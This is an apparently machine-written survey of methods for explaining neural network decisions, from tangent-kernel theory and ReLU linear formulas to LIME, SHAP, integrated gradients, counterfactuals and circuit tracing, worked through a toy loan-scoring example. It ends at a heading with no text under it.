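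Eichin and colleagues say that their framework is not designed to provide causal explanations. They tested their scores on data attribution, which means estimating what would happen without certain training examples. The scores did about as well as an older method, TracIn, and slightly worse than another, TRAK, but none of the methods did well. Influence functions and the newer method MAGIC are designed to estimate this directly.

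The division isn't unique either. Bell and colleagues point out that the straight line is only one valid path between two sets of weights, and that changing the weights one at a time would give the same outputs from a different kernel. Suppose an applicant's score is u × v, and one training step raises both weights from 1 to 2, so the score rises from 1 to 4. One borrower's record caused the whole change in u, and another's caused the whole change in v. Along the straight line, each borrower contributes 1.5. If u changes first, the first borrower contributes 1 and the second contributes 2. The total is 3 either way, and the training run gives no reason to prefer either split, although the straight line does treat the two borrowers alike.

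The formula also doesn't distinguish good networks from bad ones. A network trained on shuffled repayment records satisfies it just as well as one trained on the real records. In a subtler example, Courtois and colleagues trained networks to fill in the space between border points on a line, which a simple counting rule does perfectly. One architecture learned the rule and made almost no errors on lines with twice as many border points as it had trained on. When they enlarged one of its filters, it never learned the rule. They also trained a larger network to fill in two-dimensional shapes. It was almost 100 percent accurate on familiar ones, but its answer for a more complicated shape overlapped the correct one by only 51 percent.

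Domingos's theorem covers all of these networks. The network that learned the counting rule doesn't fit the common reading that the theorem shows networks can only interpolate between their training examples, though the failure on the complicated shape does. To explain one wrong output, an engineer would have to look at the actual similarities, because the theorem alone doesn't indicate what they will be.

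### Testing a kernel substitute against the network

Calculating a kernel along the whole training path takes a lot of computation. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a substitute that takes less would work. They used only the finished network's tangent kernel, simplified so that any input has a similarity of 1 to itself. They then fitted new weights to the original training data to produce a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network.

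Engel and colleagues compared the probability that each model gave to the correct class on test inputs. Earlier studies had mostly compared accuracy, which doesn't show whether two models make the same mistakes. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both models rank all the test inputs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Leaving ties aside, the share of pairs of inputs that the models rank the same way is (1 + τ)/2.

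| Network and task | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's difference, in points | τ | Pairs ranked alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two digits | 99.6% | +0.03 | 0.71 | 85% |
| Convolutional, two digits | 98.4% | −0.2 | 0.86 | 93% |
| Convolutional, two kinds of photo | 94.9% | −2.1 | 0.71 | 86% |
| Convolutional, two kinds of clothing | 98.0% | −2.2 | 0.88 | 94% |
| ResNet18, ten kinds of photo | 93.1% | −0.3 | 0.78 | 89% |
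| ResNet34, ten kinds of photo | 93.3% | −0.3 | 0.79 | 89% |
| MobileNetV2, ten kinds of photo | 93.9% | −0.4 | 0.70 | 85% |
| BERT, grammatical sentences | 83.4% | −0.1 | 0.78 | 89% |

These are good results for a model fitted without the network's outputs, but they are less reassuring for someone who wants to explain one decision. For most of these networks, the surrogate ranks 11 to 15 percent of pairs in the opposite order, so it may well give a different decision from the network's on a borderline applicant. The fitted weights also don't come from Domingos's theorem, so the theorem's exactness doesn't carry over to the surrogate.

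The choice of kernel also matters. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) shows that several popular ways of explaining a prediction by training examples, including influence functions, amount to different choices of kernel. For ResNet18, Engel and colleagues got a τ of 0.78 with their tangent kernel and 0.63 with a kernel that measured similarity by the network's last layer before the output. The tangent kernel took 389 hours to compute, but an approximation using random projections took just over an hour and reached 0.74.

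In every case they looked at, most of the score came from small contributions spread over the training data, not from a handful of examples. They warn that showing someone only the top few examples can therefore mislead, although they think their way of scaling the kernel is partly responsible for the even spread. So if a refused applicant asked which past borrowers were behind the decision, the answer might be that nearly all of them contributed a little.

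The method did much better at finding the cause of a planted error. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and relabeled them as one chosen class, so the network learned to assign that class to anything with a yellow square. They then flagged a test image as tampered with if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With the tangent kernel, this rule caught every tampered image and almost never flagged a clean one. For an engineer, this explains why the network gave a particular output, and it uses a kernel that theorists had developed to study networks in general. It helped that the planted cause was simple and shared by a tenth of the training data.

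### An exact linear formula for each input

A second general theory ignores training and starts from the finished network. Once we know which ReLU units are on for a given input, meaning that their totals are positive, the network only multiplies and adds, so it reduces to a linear formula. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, prove this for a large class of networks, including most standard image classifiers, and write the output as

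f(x) = A[x]x + B[x]

The square brackets mean that the matrix A and the vector B depend only on which region of the input space x falls in. The lender's unit has two regions. Wherever 2d + m is greater than 1, the formula is 2d + m − 1, and everywhere else it is 0. The applicant at (1, 1) is in the first region, so the refusal breaks down exactly into 2 for debt, 1 for missed payments and −1 for the bias.

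Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, turned this into a tool and tried it on credit risk in home lending. Two of the five worked at Wells Fargo. To get the formula for one applicant, the tool records which units are on, sets the weights of the others to zero, and multiplies the layers together. The six hidden units in their demonstration network could be on or off in 64 combinations, but only 22 occur. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) therefore lists ReLU networks among the models that give "exact local interpretability without needing post-hoc explanations".

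The formula is exact, but only within its region. Suppose the lender adds a second unit that reacts to frequent missed payments:

score = max(0, 2d + m − 1) + 2 × max(0, m − 0.5)

At (1, 1) both units are on, the formula is 2d + 3m − 2, and the score is 3. If the applicant's debt can't change, then by this formula cutting m to 1/3 would bring the score down to the limit of 1. But the second unit switches off at m = 0.5, and below that missed payments count only a third as much. The true score at m = 1/3 is about 1.33, so the applicant would still be refused and would have to get m down to 0. The formula is exact for the original decision but misleading as advice, because the nearest accepted point lies in another region, where a different formula applies.

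Large networks can have a vast number of regions, some of them tiny. Sudjianto and colleagues found regions with only one training example, which they call a critical issue for networks with many more parameters than necessary. Two nearly identical applicants could then get quite different formulas, each of them exact. To address this, they merge neighbouring regions with similar formulas and absorb single-example regions into their neighbours. This makes the formulas more stable, but the result is a simplified network rather than the one that made the decision.

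Most language models use smooth functions in place of the ReLU, so the models don't divide into linear regions. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, still gets a linear formula for a model by freezing its nonlinear parts at the values they take for one text. For models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the formula reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", a small Llama model predicts "most", and the strongest patterns in its formula correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and "most" and "one" on the output side.

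Golden's formula holds for that exact text but not for texts close to it, so it is weaker than the ReLU version. The same method makes x² linear at x = 3. Freezing one of the two factors gives 3x, which correctly equals 9. But the slope of 3x is 3, half the true slope of 6 at that point, and at x = 3.1 the formula gives 9.3 instead of 9.61. A frozen formula can therefore reproduce an output exactly and still be wrong about how a small change to the input would affect it.

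## The view that each decision needs its own local explanation

Anyone who can run the lender's network on chosen inputs can lower the debt figure in an applicant's data, see how the score changes, and learn something about why the network refused that applicant. They don't need a theorem about networks or an explanation of why gradient descent worked. People who hold the third view therefore look for the explanation in the trained model and the individual case.

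In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) assume that the model is already trained and treat it as a function from inputs to a score. Researchers call such methods post hoc because the explanation comes after the prediction. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), these methods are attractive because people can keep an accurate but opaque model and still recover some account of its reasoning.

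### Why a summary of the whole model isn't enough

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues argued for methods that explain each decision separately. At the time, most tools for finding important features gave one answer for a whole dataset. Baehrens and colleagues called this an "ensemble view" and warned that it can miss effects that cancel out across cases.

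One of their examples used a classic dataset of measurements from 150 irises of three species. They trained a model to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, then explained its answer for each test flower. Smaller petals distinguished *Iris setosa* from versicolor, and larger petals distinguished *Iris virginica*. A summary of the whole model could report that petal size matters, but someone asking about one flower would also want to know in which direction.

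Explaining a single prediction can also expose faults that average accuracy hides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. But when they explained one prediction, the important words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier would probably have failed on posts from anywhere else.

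### Gradients

Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient as their explanation. It lists how fast, and in which direction, the model's output changes as each feature rises slightly. For the refused applicant at (1, 1), the lender's score max(0, 2d + m − 1) rises at a rate of 2 with debt and 1 with missed payments.

A rate isn't yet a share of the score. A common way to get shares is to multiply each rate by the feature's value:

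attributionᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This method assigns 2 to the applicant's debt and 1 to missed payments, as the exact linear formula for ReLU networks does. But it leaves out the formula's bias term of −1, so the total is 3 instead of 2.

Gradients describe the function only very close to the input, so they can miss features that matter where the function is flat. Suppose the lender caps all scores at 1.5. The applicant is still refused, but a slight change in debt or missed payments no longer affects the score, so both attributions drop to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a similar one-feature example and conclude that gradients alone are unsuitable for attribution.

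Depth can also make gradients too noisy to be reliable explanations. Samek and colleagues fed an image classifier successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output itself did. In the worst case, the number of places where a ReLU network's gradient jumps grows exponentially with depth. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. General theory can't supply the applicant's attributions, but it gives an engineer a reason not to trust a raw gradient from a very deep network.

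### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues avoid gradients altogether. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), replaces the model near one input with a surrogate simple enough to read:

1. Make altered copies of the input by removing some of its features at random. In an image, this can mean turning patches grey.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, with more weight on copies that are closer to the original.
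4. Fit a weighted sum of the features to the model's outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The surrogate g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for copy z, π(z) is that copy's weight, and Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates, for instance by limiting how many features they use. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and the user chooses σ.

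If removing a feature means setting it to 0, the applicant has only four possible copies, counting the original:

| Features kept | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Debt only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Missed payments only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit gives debt a coefficient of 1.5 and missed payments a coefficient of 0.5. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become 1.67 and 0.67. As σ shrinks further, they approach 2 and 1. So the size of the neighbourhood changes the explanation, and the model doesn't determine what that size should be.

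The surrogate is also only an approximation. With equal weights, it gives the applicant a score of 1.75 instead of 2. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users can measure this error and report it with the explanation. When a model has many features, LIME can try only a sample of the possible copies, which adds another source of error. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this uncertainty as a reason to be cautious about LIME's explanations.

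### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

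- n is the number of features.
- S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the set.
- v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order. The second is the effect of adding feature i to those in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of adding feature i over all orders.

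The applicant has two features, which can be added in two orders. If debt is added first, the score goes from 0 to 1 and then to 2, so each feature contributes 1. If missed payments are added first, the score stays at 0 and then rises to 2, so debt contributes 2 and missed payments contribute 0. The average contributions are 1.5 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments.

With 20 features there are already more than a million sets to evaluate, so most software estimates the values. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses particular weights and no penalty. In their version, Kernel SHAP, a copy with k of its n features present has the weight

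(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weight is infinite when all the features are present and when none are, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly in those two cases. For the applicant, the surrogate's score is now exactly 2.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the gradient but collected it along a whole path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, the reference input against which it measures each feature's effect, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

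IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. The integral is the feature's average slope along the path, and the formula multiplies it by how far the feature moved.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the applicant's debt and missed payments rise together along the path, and the score at fraction α is max(0, 3α − 1). The unit is off for the first third of the path, so both slopes are zero there. For the remaining two-thirds, the slope is 2 for debt and 1 for missed payments. Debt therefore gets 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 and missed payments get 1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67, which add up to 2.

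The method also works for the capped score. The slopes are zero at both ends of the path, but the score rises along a stretch in between that is half the path's length. Debt gets 1 and missed payments get 0.5, which add up to the capped score of 1.5. For a real network, software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually brought the total within 5 percent of the correct figure.

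### Why the numbers differ

| Method | Debt | Missed payments | Total | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 | Slopes at (1, 1), multiplied by the feature values |
| LIME, weight halved per removal | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 | Coefficients of the best-fitting simple model |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Average effect of adding each feature to the others |
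| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | Slopes collected as both features rise together |

None of these rows contains an error. The applicant's score is 2 + 1 − 1, and the rows differ only in how they assign the −1. Because of this bias, debt and missed payments must together reach a threshold before they raise the score. The lender's function determines the size of the threshold but not how to divide it between the two features. Gradient times input subtracts it from neither feature, and Shapley values subtract 0.5 from each. Integrated gradients divide it in proportion to the weights, subtracting 0.67 from debt and 0.33 from missed payments.

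The methods can disagree more sharply than this. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

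### The axioms

Since nobody has a list of correct attributions to check against, supporters of these methods argue from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Four of them are common to both methods:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
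- *Symmetry*: two features that play exactly the same role get equal shares.
- *Linearity*: if a model is the sum of two simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets all four conditions for any game with a finite number of players. The loan example shows how the proof works. Write D = 1 if debt is present and 0 if not, and M likewise for missed payments. The four scores in the table of copies then fit the formula

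score = D + D × M

The first term depends only on debt, so by the dummy and completeness axioms debt gets its full value of 1. In the second term the two features are interchangeable, so by symmetry each gets 0.5. By linearity, these add up to 1.5 for debt and 0.5 for the other feature. Any game splits into terms of this kind, so the axioms determine the attributions in every game.

Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem replaces some of these axioms. It requires completeness (which they call local accuracy), zero credit for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's attribution must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a full proof of uniqueness from four conditions, including restricted forms of symmetry and consistency.

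Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions. They reject two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, partly because they violate this requirement. Both methods pass the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, by fixed rules. For the lender's single unit, the simplest rules happen to give the same 1.33 and 0.67 as integrated gradients, but in larger networks the result can depend on how the layers compute the function. That would be awkward for a lender, since two random seeds could produce networks that treat every applicant identically but have different explanations.

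Implementation invariance also means that the attributions depend only on what Räz calls the learned function F, not on the machinery M. People who want to know how the network reached its score will regard this limit as a defect.

According to a theorem that Sundararajan and colleagues take from economics, only methods that integrate a model's gradients along a path satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance together. Among single paths, only the straight line always treats symmetric features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives this straight-line method, called integrated gradients, from other sets of axioms.

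But the argument for the straight line applies only to methods that use a single path. Shapley values average over several paths, each of which changes one feature at a time, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that this average satisfies the same axioms. The axioms rule out many bad methods, but both 1.5 and 1.33 are consistent with them.

### What the axioms leave open

The theorems also take the baseline as given. Here are the Shapley values for the same applicant and the same model with four different baselines:

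| Baseline | Its score | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Debt is the whole explanation in the second row and no part of it in the third, where the applicant and the baseline have the same debt. Integrated gradients gives the same result in every row except the first, so the choice of baseline matters far more here than the choice of method. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using a baseline with a score near zero that also conveys "a complete absence of signal", such as a black image. Both (0, 0) and (0, 1) score 0, so the first condition can't separate them, and the second condition requires a judgement about what absence means.

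Zero is often a poor baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that what zero means can be arbitrary. Suppose the lender records payments made on time, p = 1 − m, instead of missed payments. The same model becomes max(0, 2d − p), and the applicant is now at d = 1, p = 0. Against a baseline of zeros, debt gets an attribution of 2 and payment history gets 0, although the model's output for every applicant is unchanged.

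*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists an axiom under which rescaling or shifting the input features should leave attributions unchanged, provided the baseline is transformed in the same way. Keeping a baseline of zeros after a shift means comparing the input with a different reference point.

The same difficulty arises with images. With a black baseline, integrated gradients always assigns zero attribution to a black pixel, even if the network used that pixel to recognise a black cat. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing.

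Some researchers use the average input as the baseline, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) cautions that a real system may never be in its average state. Others average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) describes these as ways to reduce dependence on any one baseline, but still treats the choice as a recurring practical problem. One argument for a single explicit baseline is that it makes the comparison open. An applicant who learns that they were compared with a debt-free borrower who never missed a payment can at least object to the comparison.

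#### Removing a feature from correlated data

SHAP usually replaces a missing feature with values from the data, and there is more than one way to do so. Suppose half of the lender's past borrowers were at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), so their average score was 1. The applicant's score is 1 above that average.

One approach draws the missing feature from all past borrowers, which gives debt 0.75 and missed payments 0.25. The other approach draws the missing feature only from borrowers who match the applicant on the known feature. In these records, either feature reveals the other, so each gets 0.5.

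Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but often approximate it in the first, by assuming that the features are independent. The first way runs the model on people at (1, 0) and (0, 1), who don't exist in the records, so a network's scores for them may mean very little. The second way can give credit to features that the model never uses. If the lender's score were simply 2d, missed payments would still get 0.5, because they reveal the debt.

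The uniqueness theorem doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the game someone has built from the model, and missed payments do carry information in that game. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, conclude that because there are many such games, the uniqueness result is meaningless as a defence of any one of them.

#### The score or the refusal

Someone must also decide which output to explain. The applicant's complaint is about the refusal, and the lender refuses only scores above 1. If the output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, only (1, 1) gives 1, and the Shapley values are now 0.5 each. Debt contributes three times as much as missed payments to the score, but the two contribute equally to the refusal, because the lender would have accepted the applicant if either one had been absent.

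Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found the same problem in standard statistical models. The most important feature could change, and so could the sign of an attribution, depending on whether they explained a probability, its log-odds or the final decision.

Each feature's share of the score also depends on how the features are listed. If the lender splits debt into card debt and other debt, with half of the applicant's total in each, then any one of the three features alone gives a score of 0, any two give 1, and all three give 2. Each feature's share is therefore 0.67. The combined share of debt falls from 1.5 to 1.33, and that of missed payments rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although nothing about the applicant has changed. The split does not affect integrated gradients, which is perhaps a small point in their favour.

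#### The methods in 2026

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, organise the field around such decisions. Their taxonomy has five:

| Choice | Question | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP and its variants |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | By what route from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients and its variants |
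| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME and methods that cover parts of the input |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the layers? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They think attributions should change with the baseline, and they fault anyone who hides the baseline or presents one result as canonical. They propose a ten-item checklist for published attributions, which includes the output explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline and the number of samples.

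They also cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think one can learn about the model from such a disagreement only if the methods made the same choices.

This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it leaves a lot of work to other people. A lender could follow the whole checklist and still pick the baseline that makes its decision look best. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't establish that an attribution is faithful to the model, so faithfulness has to be tested separately.

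The methods are also much better suited to explaining a decision on a loan application than a chatbot's answer. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models "largely an open problem". The same prompt can produce different answers, gradients for the largest models take a lot of computation, and it isn't clear whether to assign credit to tokens, phrases or whole documents.

### Counterfactual explanations

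A loan applicant may have little use for knowing how much each input contributed to a score. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that people don't need an account of a model's internal logic to understand a decision, contest it, or try to get a different result next time. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

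They also doubt that local surrogates such as LIME would help ordinary people. A surrogate has to trade off accuracy, simplicity and the size of the region it covers, and nobody had worked out how to explain those limits to a lay audience. A counterfactual explanation is narrower because it describes only what would happen if one set of inputs changed and the others stayed the same.

The lender's refused applicant can bring the score down to the limit of 1 by changing either debt or missed payments alone. Cutting debt from 1 to 0.5 gives a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is just low enough. If debt stays at 1, missed payments have to fall to 0. Neither result depends on the choice of baseline.

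Attributions are a poor guide to these changes. A clean record brings the applicant's score down from 2 to 1, and the lender accepts. But the Shapley value of missed payments was 0.5, so the applicant might expect the score to fall only to 1.5 and conclude that a clean record wouldn't help. The value of 0.5 is an average that includes a case in which the applicant has no debt.

#### Finding the nearest accepted input

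With two features, anyone can find these changes by hand. For larger models, Wachter and colleagues use the same kind of optimisation that trains a network, but they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + dist(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and dist measures how far x′ is from the real input x. The first term penalizes outputs far from y′, and the second penalizes large changes to the input. The search repeats with a larger λ each time until the output is close enough to y′.

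If we set the target to 1 and add up the absolute changes in the two features, λ = 1 gives a debt of 0.625 and a score of 1.25, while λ = 10 gives a debt of 0.5125 and a score of 1.025. As λ increases, the debt approaches 0.5, with missed payments unchanged. In practice, the lender would set the target slightly below 1 so that the search ends on the accepted side.

The result depends on how the search measures distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest accepted point is (0.6, 0.8), which requires changes to both features. Wachter and colleagues prefer to add up absolute changes, because this tends to alter only a few features and so produces advice that people can follow. They also divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature varies among people in the data:

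dist(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

If the deviation were 0.1 for debt and 0.3 for missed payments, halving the debt would be a distance of 0.5/0.1 = 5, while clearing the missed payments would be a distance of 1/0.3 = 3.3, so the clean payment record would be the nearest counterfactual. Counterfactuals therefore avoid the baseline problem but require a choice of distance. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still describes counterfactual explanations by the minimal change that flips the prediction, and what counts as minimal depends on that choice.

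Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search gave some students a race of 0.3 or −1.0, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, it produced grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing the distance along each feature by that feature's spread made the grade averages realistic.

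The experiment also gave direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. When race was restricted to 0 or 1, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race to white. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way the decision could have been different. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which would also help an applicant whose nearest counterfactual involves something they can't change.

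For images, the nearest counterfactual may be useless. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers run almost the same search, and they often find that a change too small for a person to see flips the answer. The altered picture is close to the original, but a camera would probably never produce it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must describe a world that is possible as well as nearby, and that counterfactuals for images won't be reliable explanations until researchers can describe what real images have in common.

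## The view that one must understand the particular trained model

The image classifier CLIP learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A feature attribution would highlight the label, and a counterfactual explanation would show that the answer changes without it. But Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that highlighting the label doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the writing and not the fruit. Researchers found the reason inside the network, where some neurons respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about those neurons can explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

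People who hold the fourth view want this kind of knowledge about one trained model. Such knowledge is narrower than a theory of all networks but covers more than one decision. Most of them work in mechanistic interpretability, which looks for mechanisms inside trained networks. A rival camp, led by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, would make that search unnecessary by using only models that people can understand directly.

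### Why separate explanations may not add up

Kästner and Crook use "divide-and-conquer" to describe the usual practice of developing many explanation methods and picking one to suit each situation. They accept that this can work well. LIME helps people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations show applicants what to change. But someone could collect thousands of such explanations and still not know how the network's parts work together, which would leave them little basis for predicting what it will do with a new kind of input. Testing can't replace that knowledge, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

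This argument is stronger for a regulator or an engineer than for a refused applicant. The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand their capacities and limitations, which goes well beyond any one case. An applicant may need only one correct answer, and Kästner and Crook concede that existing methods are sometimes enough for that. They also admit that research on mechanisms takes much more time, money and skill, and may be justified only when the stakes are high.

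### Taking a network apart

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) borrows a procedure from philosophers who study how biologists explain living things. The first step, decomposition, breaks a behaviour into smaller tasks. The second, localisation, assigns each task to a part of the system. An optional third step, recomposition, rebuilds the behaviour from the parts to check that nothing important is missing.

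The lender's network with two units is small enough to try this on:

score = max(0, 2d + m − 1) + 2 × max(0, m − 0.5)

The first unit measures the overall burden of debt and missed payments, and the second adds a surcharge for frequent missed payments. We can test this description by switching off one unit at a time. The applicant at (1, 1) scores 3. Switching off the second unit lowers the score to 2, which still means refusal, but switching off the first lowers it to 1, and the lender accepts. Ben, at (0.5, 1), scores 2, with 1 from each unit, so switching off either one would get him the loan. The same description of the units covers both refusals, but removing the surcharge would reverse only Ben's, so we still need the input to explain either decision.

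Rabiza uses a much larger example from InceptionV1, an image classifier, as do Kästner and Crook. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that seemed to detect curves, then followed their connections back to the input. Early neurons detect simple edge patterns, later ones combine these into lines, and the curve detectors combine the lines. To rule out that the neurons recognised only particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different fills and colours. Finally, they set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same scheme, and it responded to images much as the original did. The circuit, or group of connected neurons that detects curves, has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe it.

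Individual neurons are often poor units of analysis because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity across many neurons. They call these patterns "features", but "internal features" distinguishes them more clearly from features of the input, such as debt or missed payments. In a 2023 study that Rabiza describes, Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 internal features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge who didn't know which were which found the internal features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

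Critics doubt that anyone can understand a model with 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers don't have to examine each number, because they look for patterns that involve many parameters at once and often recur. Researchers also have an advantage over neuroscientists, since they know every weight and can run any experiment they like. Kästner and Crook think researchers can find out how cleanly a given network divides into parts only by trying to divide it.

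### Tracing one answer through a language model

Anthropic's attribution graphs are the most developed attempt to find the mechanism behind a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. One prompt in the second paper is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The aim was to find out whether the model works out the state first or has simply memorised the answer.

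Attention layers in a language model move information between tokens, and layers called MLPs process the information at each token. The method replaces the MLPs:

1. Train a replacement. A second network learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs from internal features, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any moment. The version for Haiku has 30 million internal features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
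2. Fit the replacement to one prompt. The researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where information moves, at the values they had for this prompt.
3. Calculate the connections. The total input to each internal feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. If a "Dallas" feature had an activity of 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 1.5.
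4. Remove the weak parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes in the graph by a factor of 10, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by only 20 percent.
5. Name what remains. People look at texts in which each internal feature is active, give it a label, and group features that play similar roles.

In the finished graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, these features promote "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut to the answer alongside this two-step route.

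After step 2, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model for this prompt, but only because the error terms force it to. Like Golden's frozen formulas, it may still respond wrongly to a change. The researchers therefore tested the graph by changing activity inside the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because there would be no reason to expect "Sacramento" if the model had simply memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

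### How often the tracing works

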